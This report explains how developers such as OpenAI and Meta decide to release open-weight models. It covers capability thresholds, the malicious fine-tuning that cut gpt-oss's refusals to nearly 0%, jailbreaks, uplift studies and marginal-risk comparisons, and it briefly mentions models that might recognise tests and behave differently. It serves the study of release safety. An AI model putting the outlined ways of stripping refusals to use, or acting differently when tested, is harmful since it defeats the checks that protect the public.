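# How AI developers internally decide to release open-weight models

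## What an open-weight release decision involves and how outsiders learn about it

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests) without receiving the file. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The release decision is the developer's choice of whether, when and on what terms to publish them.

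Open-weight models are often called "open source", a term that usually overstates how much the developer has released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and training code. Someone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model but cannot retrain it from scratch or inspect its training data. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation have each published definitions that treat openness as a matter of degree, depending on which components the developer releases and under which licence.

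OpenAI sells access to models on its own servers but also published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta released the open-weight Llama models and, in October 2026, Muse Spark Open. The French company Mistral also publishes open weights, including Mistral Large 4, but has disclosed much less about how it decides to do so. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), where developers include Z.ai, which makes GLM, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, whose models share its name.

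### Why the decision is harder than launching a hosted product

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine its internals and lets organisations run it on their own premises when sensitive data must stay there. But the developer permanently gives up control of the released model.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have. Because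 a developer can't undo an open-weight release, waiting keeps both options available.

Hosting a model also lets a company check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, and screen requests and answers with separate filtering software. Developers can ship a filter with open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. If a flaw is found later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it protects only the users who install it.

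The remaining protections are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, and this can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the model will produce them when prompted in the right way. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result.

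Hosted models can be misused in some of the same ways as open-weight models. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to override the guardrails of hosted models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, work on both kinds of model. The largest open-weight models also require a good deal of computing power and expertise, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

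The most durable protection seems to be keeping the model from learning a dangerous capability in the first place. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up against fine-tuning far better than refusals do, though a user can still supply the missing information through documents or a search tool. A developer has to choose filtering before training starts, so it makes some of the decisions that affect the safety of an open release long before anyone meets to approve one.

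### The steps, in order

Developers' procedures differ, but OpenAI and Meta describe much the same sequence of steps in their main policy documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version.

A developer first plans the form of release, because the later steps depend on it. Meta distinguishes internal, limited, controlled, closed and open deployment, and records the planned form along with the model's expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs. It uses this record to choose a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies', and tracks the new model against them. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to vetted researchers, then through an API, and then as open weights. Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3. A company that hosts a model and later decides to release its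 weights may have to repeat the assessment. OpenAI lists releasing weights as a change that can make its earlier reports inapplicable.

Testers try to find out how much a trained model could do in dangerous hands, usually by working with a version that does not refuse requests. OpenAI and Meta both look at biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; OpenAI also tests for AI self-improvement, and Meta for loss of control. Automated tests come first, followed by slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour), where the early results call for it. Testers also try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. For open weights, both companies' policies extend this to fine-tuning, since an attacker could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI's testing produces a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory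 Group, an internal body that reviews the evidence and advises the leadership. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because people keep finding better techniques. Those techniques are a reason to retest a hosted model, but they may arrive after an open-weight release, when the decision can no longer be changed.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, under a company's policy, triggers safeguards or blocks release. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Meta has three ratings (moderate or lower, high, and critical), which it assigns mainly by asking whether a model could "substantially contribute"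 to a defined route to catastrophe.

Some cut-offs are numerical. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a series of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, it gets a provisional rating of high, and the planned deployment waits until harder tests are complete. The final rating is still a judgement, which OpenAI describes as "holistic", so an outsider who had all the scores might not be able to reproduce it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because so little prevents users from accessing the capability. Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases, and adjusts the testing to suit each.

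A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. OpenAI describes them in a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could occur, the measures against it, and evidence of how well those measures work. For malicious users, the company can argue that they will fail to extract the capability, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If OpenAI publishes the weights to everyone, it can no longer rely on monitoring or restricted access, and users can fine-tune the model, which weakens the argument that they will fail to extract the capability. An open release of a High model is therefore much harder to justify than a hosted one, although the same rule governs both.

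Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. For open-weight models, it depends largely on whether the model still refuses harmful requests once other people can modify it. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of this risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Developers also weigh marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk.

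Residual risk and marginal risk can differ sharply. A model that would be of real use to attackers has a high residual risk, but it may add almost no risk if an equally able model is already free to download. Thinking Machines Lab used similar reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), concluding that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It may do so only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. When developers judge releases by marginal risk, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can each be accepted and still add up to a large one.

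**Sign-off** is the final approval by a named person or body. Under OpenAI's policy, the chief executive or a delegate decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Under Meta's, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. They can approve the release, send the model back for more testing, or ask for further safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, the company also documents why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If such a condition arises, OpenAI can restrict a hosted model but not weights that people have already downloaded.

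The developer publishes the model by uploading its weights, often to a platform such as Hugging Face, with a licence and a model card, which describes the model and its test results. Meta also promises a preparedness report, a longer account of the severe risks, the safeguards and the reasons for deployment. Both companies reserve the right to redact what they publish.

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

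Most of these steps happen out of public view. Anyone reconstructing them has to distinguish between what a company's policy requires, what the company says it did, and what outsiders have confirmed.

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve such documents against 65 criteria and concluded that published documentation alone cannot show whether companies keep their commitments. Outside checks of compliance remain limited, and there is no standard external audit, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

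Policies are still useful evidence. Once a company has named an approver and promised a report, outsiders know what to ask for and can notice if the report doesn't appear. However, they need to consult the right version of the policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an earlier Meta framework under which a high rating meant "do not release". Meta's current version permits deployment of a model with that rating once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

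Model cards and preparedness reports give more direct evidence of the decision, since in them the company describes tests it says it ran. With open weights, unlike with hosted models, outsiders have the model itself and can repeat a test. Competitors can do so too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, Anthropic published a report in September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk. Such studies can expose an overstated safety claim, but they reveal little about what the developer knew when it decided, which results it left out, or whether anyone objected. Casper and colleagues also complain that model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered.

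An outside reviewer can confirm that an examination took place and what it found. The reviewer's own statement is stronger evidence than the developer's paraphrase of it. Thinking Machines Lab names four organisations that tested Inkling before release (Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research). This is the company's own account, but others can check it with those organisations. Reviewers can vouch only for what the developer let them see, and they may never learn whether their findings changed the outcome.

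Executives' remarks show when a company stated its intention to release a model's weights and what reasons it chose to give. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026), Meta promised in August 2026 to open the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model within weeks, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay of more than 6,000 words on the company's approach. The promise is good evidence of what Meta wanted the public to expect, but it does not establish whether the risk review had finished by then or could still have stopped the release.

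Court records are rarer but can be much stronger evidence. A lawsuit may bring out testimony under oath, or internal messages written at the time of the decision and not intended for publication. But the parties choose documents that bear on their dispute, which may concern copyright or a contract, so safety review may come up only in passing. The absence of a review from a court file is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

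Press reports sometimes reveal details that no company would publish, such as a rushed test or an internal objection. These details usually come from employees who will not give their names. Readers cannot judge how much these employees saw or why they spoke to the reporter, so a document or a second independent account makes a report much more credible. A story that only repeats a company's announcement confirms only that the company made it.

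## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, five of its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which the researchers call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Google and Meta had reported how often Gemma and Llama 3 refused unsafe requests when they released those models. The researchers object that such figures describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker can retrain. They write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

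### The assumed attacker and the two stages of training

The value of an MFT result depends on the attacker the test imitates. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. Anyone who could would gain little from the release. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Few real attackers have training methods that good. But a government weapons programme might have more money and better data, so the study is a more convincing upper estimate of what criminals and small groups could do with the model than of what states could do.

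In the first stage, the researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, despite OpenAI's extensive safety training. With mild tuning, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The second stage raised the model's ability in one field at a time. For biology, the researchers trained it to look things up with a web browser and gave it specialist questions and exercises. They added practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this material.

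For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. It did no such training for AI self-improvement, the remaining category in its policy. OpenAI thought gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that category and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

### The tests and their results

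Most of OpenAI's biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for the steps that an attacker would find difficult. OpenAI did not test whether anyone could build a weapon with the model.

One test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades the answers against a rubric. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, which people learn from colleagues or by doing an experiment themselves. ProtocolQA consists of 108 questions about published laboratory procedures with an error introduced. The model being tested reads what went wrong in the experiment and must explain in a short answer how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its 52 procedures come from scientists who had used them in their own laboratories, and their versions are not online, so a model can't have memorised the answers or look them up.

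The researchers tested hacking with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which they had kept out of the training, and a "cyber range" of five simulated networks. On the range, a model has to plan an attack and chain several steps together.

The table combines the baselines and results in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) with those in the MFT paper.

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
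|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | About 20% (experts) | Above the baseline |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median of 19 PhD scientists); 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 PhD experts) | Below the baseline |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
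| Cyber range | None | 0% without hints |

An 80th-percentile expert scored higher than about four-fifths of the experts tested. On the tacit-knowledge test, the consensus baseline is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. That is much harder to beat than a single good expert's score, so whether the model "beat the experts" on that test depends on which baseline is used. The choice doesn't matter on ProtocolQA, because every model scored below even the median scientist.

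In biology, the model did well at recalling and explaining knowledge but poorly at working out why an experiment had failed. However, all the models scored above the human average of 40% on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI also ran. Those questions are multiple choice, whereas ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench require the model to write its own diagnosis.

Some of the margins are also uncertain. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so a score near 36% could be off by as much as 13 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. OpenAI's model card and paper also differ in places. The card describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as a consensus score, while the paper describes it as the 80th-percentile expert's score. The card lists o3 as still the best model on tacit knowledge, but in the paper the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores one point higher. The researchers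 tested a near-final version of the model and the card covers the released one, which may explain the second difference but not the first.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests on the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues report that the model performed about as well as o3 on average across four automated tests. The model card, which also covers SecureBio's manual red-teaming and longer tasks, describes the model as below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both statements are OpenAI's summaries of work done with or by SecureBio.

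Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. It raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser also helped little. The model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers tried three other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

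No model completed any scenario on the cyber range without help. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded when the testers supplied a rough plan of attack, but the model card reports that none did.

### How mixed scores became "not High"

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps novices, but none of the tests above involved a novice. They compared the model with experts on selected tasks, and someone then has to judge from the scores how much the model would help a novice with bad intentions.

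Wallace and colleagues leave that holistic judgement to others, who also consider threat models (accounts of how an attack would unfold), available safeguards and other factors. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. According to the model card, the model did not meet the company's indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging in biology. It also works only with text, which limits its use in a laboratory where people need to interpret what they see.

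The card does not explain how the group weighed the tests, but the first shortcoming suggests a line of reasoning. A person making a biological weapon has to get a series of experiments to work. If the model can't help when one fails, a novice will probably get stuck, however well the model explains the theory. A low score on a step that every attacker has to complete can therefore outweigh high scores elsewhere, and averaging all the tests would have hidden that low score.

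This reasoning makes the verdict depend heavily on two tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping it was more cautious if a good score would have counted towards High, but it also left an imperfect test with a lot of influence.

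The point about text is weaker, because an attacker could use a second model to describe images or type out what happened. Having to work through text is a real inconvenience for a beginner who does not know which details matter, but it would not hold back a more experienced person for long.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, so rating gpt-oss High would have been inconsistent. This argument depends on the earlier rating of o3 being right. By then, OpenAI was treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. It had launched that model less than three weeks before gpt-oss.

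For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues reason that a good score on these tests would not prove that a model had reached High, but that a poor score strongly suggests it lacks skills an autonomous attack would need. The model scored zero on the unaided cyber range.

### Measuring the effect on people

An uplift study measures something closer to what the High threshold describes. Researchers give one group of people a model, give a control group only other resources, and compare how well the two groups do.

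*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies Meta ran to test whether Llama 3 helped people plan or carry out attacks. In the first, 62 volunteers from Meta, some experienced in hacking and some novices, attempted a hacking challenge with internet access and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B as well. The model made no significant difference to either group. In the second, teams of two people with low or moderate skill spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search and other tools. Specialists assessed the plans and found no significant improvement among the teams that had Llama 3.

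These studies observed people doing tasks, which OpenAI's MFT tests did not. But there may be a moderate effect even when a result is not statistically significant, especially in a small study. In the hacking study, everyone worked without the model first, so practice or fatigue could have distorted the comparison. The attack-planning study ended with a written plan, and OpenAI's later results suggest that helping when an experiment goes wrong is harder for a model. Uplift studies are also slow, and a developer would have to repeat them for each much stronger model.

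Meta still lists uplift studies among its methods, but its current definition gives the control group existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. A study under this definition would measure what a new model adds to the models people already have, whereas the Llama 3 studies measured what a model adds to a search engine. As existing models improve, the measured uplift of a new model will tend to shrink, even if a novice with AI can do far more than a novice could in 2024.

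### Meta's rules for testing before an open release

The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, allows for uplift studies if a model does well on cheaper tests. Testers give the model tools suited to the task and enough text to work with that more wouldn't help. Staff read the transcripts to catch failures that an attacker could easily fix. Meta keeps some tests away from the teams that train the model, so that the model isn't trained to pass them, and considers whether the model might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

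If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights or offering fine-tuning as a service, it also promises "domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. This corresponds to the second stage of OpenAI's study. Meta's wording is less firm about the first stage, saying only that its preparation "may include" training a version that never refuses.

Meta's 75% trigger for harder hacking tests refers to pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten tries. The challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, each with a single target and minimal defences.

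The general measure is pass@k, for k tries. Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so its pass@10 is about 75%. A model can therefore reach Meta's trigger while failing a typical challenge about seven times out of eight. Pass@10 makes sense for security because an attacker often needs only one success and can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

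The same average success rate can also produce very different pass@10 scores. Suppose a model solves half the challenges in a category 26% of the time and never solves the others. Its average is still 13%, but its pass@10 is only about 48%, because extra tries don't help with the challenges it cannot solve. Scores also depend on the number of tries. OpenAI reported pass@12 for gpt-oss, and a model with a 13% success rate on every challenge would have a pass@12 of about 81%, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

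Tries are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing k in the formula with k^α and estimating α from the results. When α is below 1, each further try adds less than it would if the tries were independent. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They note that well-resourced attackers might manage that many when searching published code for flaws on their own computers, but that so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

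In Meta's harder tests, a model's provisional rating of high would be confirmed if it either completed a realistic attack on a company-sized network at least once in ten tries without setting off standard defences, or produced a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. The threshold for the provisional rating is lower, so a model can receive that rating while remaining well short of confirming it.

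### Whether refusal scores can justify an open release

Refusals are among the safeguards that could allow Meta to release a model it rates high. As an example of its criteria for biology, Meta says a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a refusal test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks, such as jailbreaks.

The second figure is low even for a hosted model, because it allows unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the requests made under attack. The test measures a share of requests, not repeated tries at one request. But if each try had an independent 60% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. A company hosting the model could at least notice the attempts and close the account.

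A more basic difficulty with open weights is that a refusal score describes the model before anyone retrains it. Elsewhere in the same policy, Meta commits to considering attackers who can change an open-weight model's behaviour "through continued training". In OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, retraining cut refusals to nearly 0% with little or no loss of ability. This suggests that a model that refused 80% of BioTIER requests on the day of release could refuse almost none of them after retraining. The score doesn't measure how much work that would take.

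The 80% and 40% figures alone therefore cannot justify an open release of a high-rated model, and Meta does not seem to claim that they can. It calls them illustrative, reserves the right to raise them, and requires strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower against realistic attacks. For an open release, that evidence would have to come from a model that testers had already tried to retrain. An open release is easier to justify if the model rates moderate or lower before any safeguards are added, even after domain-specific training, since the decision then does not depend on refusals.

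Refusals still have some value in an open model because they block dangerous answers for people who use it unmodified and, by default, in products built on it. Meta may also consider how much misuse would cost the person attempting it. Retraining a very large model to remove its refusals is expensive, but that expense is a barrier only until someone shares a retrained copy.

Some of Meta's criteria for loss of control have the same problem. Its examples include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. These tests also measure how a model tends to behave, which further training can change.

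Meta has since released a large open-weight model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and judged that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention whether the safeguards held up after fine-tuning, and it promised a full evaluation report later. It also refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so Meta may not have applied the April criteria.

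The announcement encourages developers to fine-tune the model. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project behind the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, describes support for doing this with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. Researchers have used both to remove refusals from other models. Ordinary developers need these tools, and supplying them probably adds little risk because a capable attacker could manage without them. But supplying them makes retraining a normal use of the model, so a safety assessment has to take it into account.

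### How well the tests predict misuse

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have got better results by dividing a task among several cooperating agents. Even these scores are therefore probably lower bounds, as OpenAI acknowledges for hacking. Tse and colleagues still regard adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step towards estimating the worst case.

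The researchers also did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly able model whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data seems to have achieved little. The comparison does not show what removing the hazardous documents achieved, or how much an attacker could gain by training the model on them.

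Some developers may hope to build weights that resist malicious fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when an attacker keeps training. The paper's attacker controls the data, the training method and the number of training steps, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can work by preventing the compliance or by making the model useless once it complies, so testers have to measure both compliance and capability. Because a defence that survives a short round of training may fail in a longer one, a developer that relies on such a defence would need to report how long its testers kept training.

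Test scores are also an imperfect measure of how much a model would help an attacker. A model that can correct written laboratory procedures may be less help to a novice who cannot describe what went wrong, while a model with a mediocre score may still be useful to someone who already has most of the necessary skills. Wallace and colleagues add that scores leave out other things that could matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up.

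No published study appears to have compared the results of malicious fine-tuning tests before a release with the misuse that followed. Such a study would be difficult because developers cannot monitor the use of open weights or, as Tse and colleagues point out, trace a particular misuse back to its source. If no attack comes to light, it could be that the tests were right, that nobody capable tried, or that someone used the model without leaving a trace. Serious biological attacks are also so rare that even several years without one would provide little evidence about the risk from any one model.

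Developers could check how far their original elicitation fell short by fine-tuning an old open-weight model again with newer methods and measuring how much its scores rise over the original estimate. Outsiders could do this for gpt-oss too, since they have the weights, although OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned versions and describes its procedure only in outline. A large rise would give the next developer a better idea of how much margin to leave, though it would not show that anyone had misused the model.

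## Comparing a model with open models already available

A model can fall short of OpenAI's High threshold and still be more dangerous than any open model already available. OpenAI therefore also asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the hazardous biological abilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI asked this only about biology, where gpt-oss was most capable. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared the model only with OpenAI's own o3.

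The researchers say they emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

### A baseline that moved

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. SecureBio also used R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available, and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than the unmodified R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues put the lead at about three to five points on average across SecureBio's four automated tests when R1 could browse the web. OpenAI says the software connecting R1 to a browser made R1's results less certain. If that software worked badly, R1's scores were too low and the true lead was smaller.

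Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. SecureBio, the outside assessor, had already finished its work, so it didn't run its four tests on either model. OpenAI ran its own follow-up comparisons and concluded that both models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio had measured a lead over the best open model of the time, and the evidence that other models had since caught up comes only from OpenAI.

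Updating the comparison to include newer open models was reasonable, since an out-of-date baseline would have overstated what gpt-oss added. But the update also made it easier to defend the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, without making gpt-oss any safer.

The results in the fine-tuning paper vary by test:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with open rivals |
|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Within noise of all three |
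| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly ahead of all three |
| SecureBio's four tests | About 3–5 points ahead of R1-0528 with browsing; the others not tested |

If every test counts equally, these results reasonably support the answer "no". However, gpt-oss led on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the two tests that its rating below High largely depended on, and a lead there matters more than a tie on recalling facts. Even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the other models on TroubleshootingBench, so the extra training cannot explain the whole lead. But all the models fell short of the human experts, so even the best of them may not help an attacker much.

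The tie on the tacit knowledge test is also weak evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model, and that R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. Scores this close do little to show which model would be most useful to an attacker.

OpenAI states its conclusion more firmly in the model card than in the paper. In the card it answers "no", while in the paper it writes that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" and describes the fine-tuned gpt-oss as generally the most capable of the open models. Days after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that one of the card's charts seemed to show a potentially substantial jump, though he saw smaller differences on other tests.

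### The effect of unequal test conditions

For the long-form biology test, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a web browser, but did neither for Kimi K2, Qwen 3 or R1. The researchers got around those three models' refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. An attacker could also fine-tune Kimi K2 and connect it to a browser.

This mismatch exaggerates how far gpt-oss advances on its rivals, so it biases the comparison against OpenAI's answer of "no". An unmodified rival should score at least as well if given the same treatment as the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's lead in a like-for-like comparison should be no larger than the measured lead. On the long-form test, the measured lead was already within noise, and equal treatment would probably have removed it or put a rival ahead. Wallace and colleagues similarly expect most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, so they argue that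 a rival that still beats it is probably the more capable model.

The argument relies on gpt-oss's measured score, g, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may not have brought out the model's full abilities. If a more skilful attacker could raise that score a lot and the rivals' scores only a little, the true lead would be larger than measured. To estimate how much browsing might add to an open model, the researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that its maker had implied was built on R1. This was a rough substitute for giving each rival the same training.

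The same mismatch makes the open models as a group look safer than they were. Unmodified scores understate what Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 could do after fine-tuning. OpenAI showed that gpt-oss added little to existing open models, but its results do not establish how close either of these two was to High.

Test scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run. The compressed gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Mowshowitz points out that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run, though he is unsure whether this matters to someone planning an attack. It could matter to a small group that cannot afford the hardware for a larger model, in which case gpt-oss could add to the risk even if the two models had identical scores.

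### Meta's reference class and "net new" outcomes

Meta uses its reference class of comparable models mainly to plan and interpret its tests. Under Meta's current policy, staff use these models to anticipate a new model's risks, choose assessments and judge whether existing safeguards would suit it. Meta also promises to test the comparable models and publish the results in its preparedness reports, including how often the models refuse requests. Nothing in the policy allows Meta to release a model simply because the comparable models are equally dangerous.

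Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* both compare the model with Meta's risk thresholds and with model families of similar capability. The announcement of Muse Spark Open compares it with other models only on capability. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date, but that does not show whether it adds to the risk from open models worldwide. The three open models that mattered most in OpenAI's comparison were all Chinese.

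The "net new" criterion determines which catastrophes Meta's policy covers. In the previous version, from February 2025, Meta (2025) included an outcome only if it could not currently be achieved "with existing tools and resources" at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or for the same cost. An AI model that anyone can download is arguably an existing tool, so once such models made a catastrophe achievable, Meta could have argued that it was no longer net new and dropped it from the policy.

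Meta's current version closes this gap by comparing a model with what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". OpenAI has an almost identical criterion, which gives tools available in 2021 as an example. OpenAI says Meta's earlier policy partly informed its own criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model adds risk beyond that of existing tools. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's policy covers only specific threats that meet all of its criteria, including "net new".

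Meta's 2025 version also made its most serious rating, critical, depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, meaning a scenario that would not occur without that particular model. If two equally dangerous models were public, neither would meet this definition, because an attacker could use either. The table shows how much each rule depends on what other developers have released.

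| Rule | Baseline | If an equally capable open model already exists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology | Tools available in 2021 | The threshold stays the same |
| OpenAI's second question | Current open models | The answer is "no" |
| Meta's critical rating, 2025 | The world without this particular model | The new model cannot be critical |
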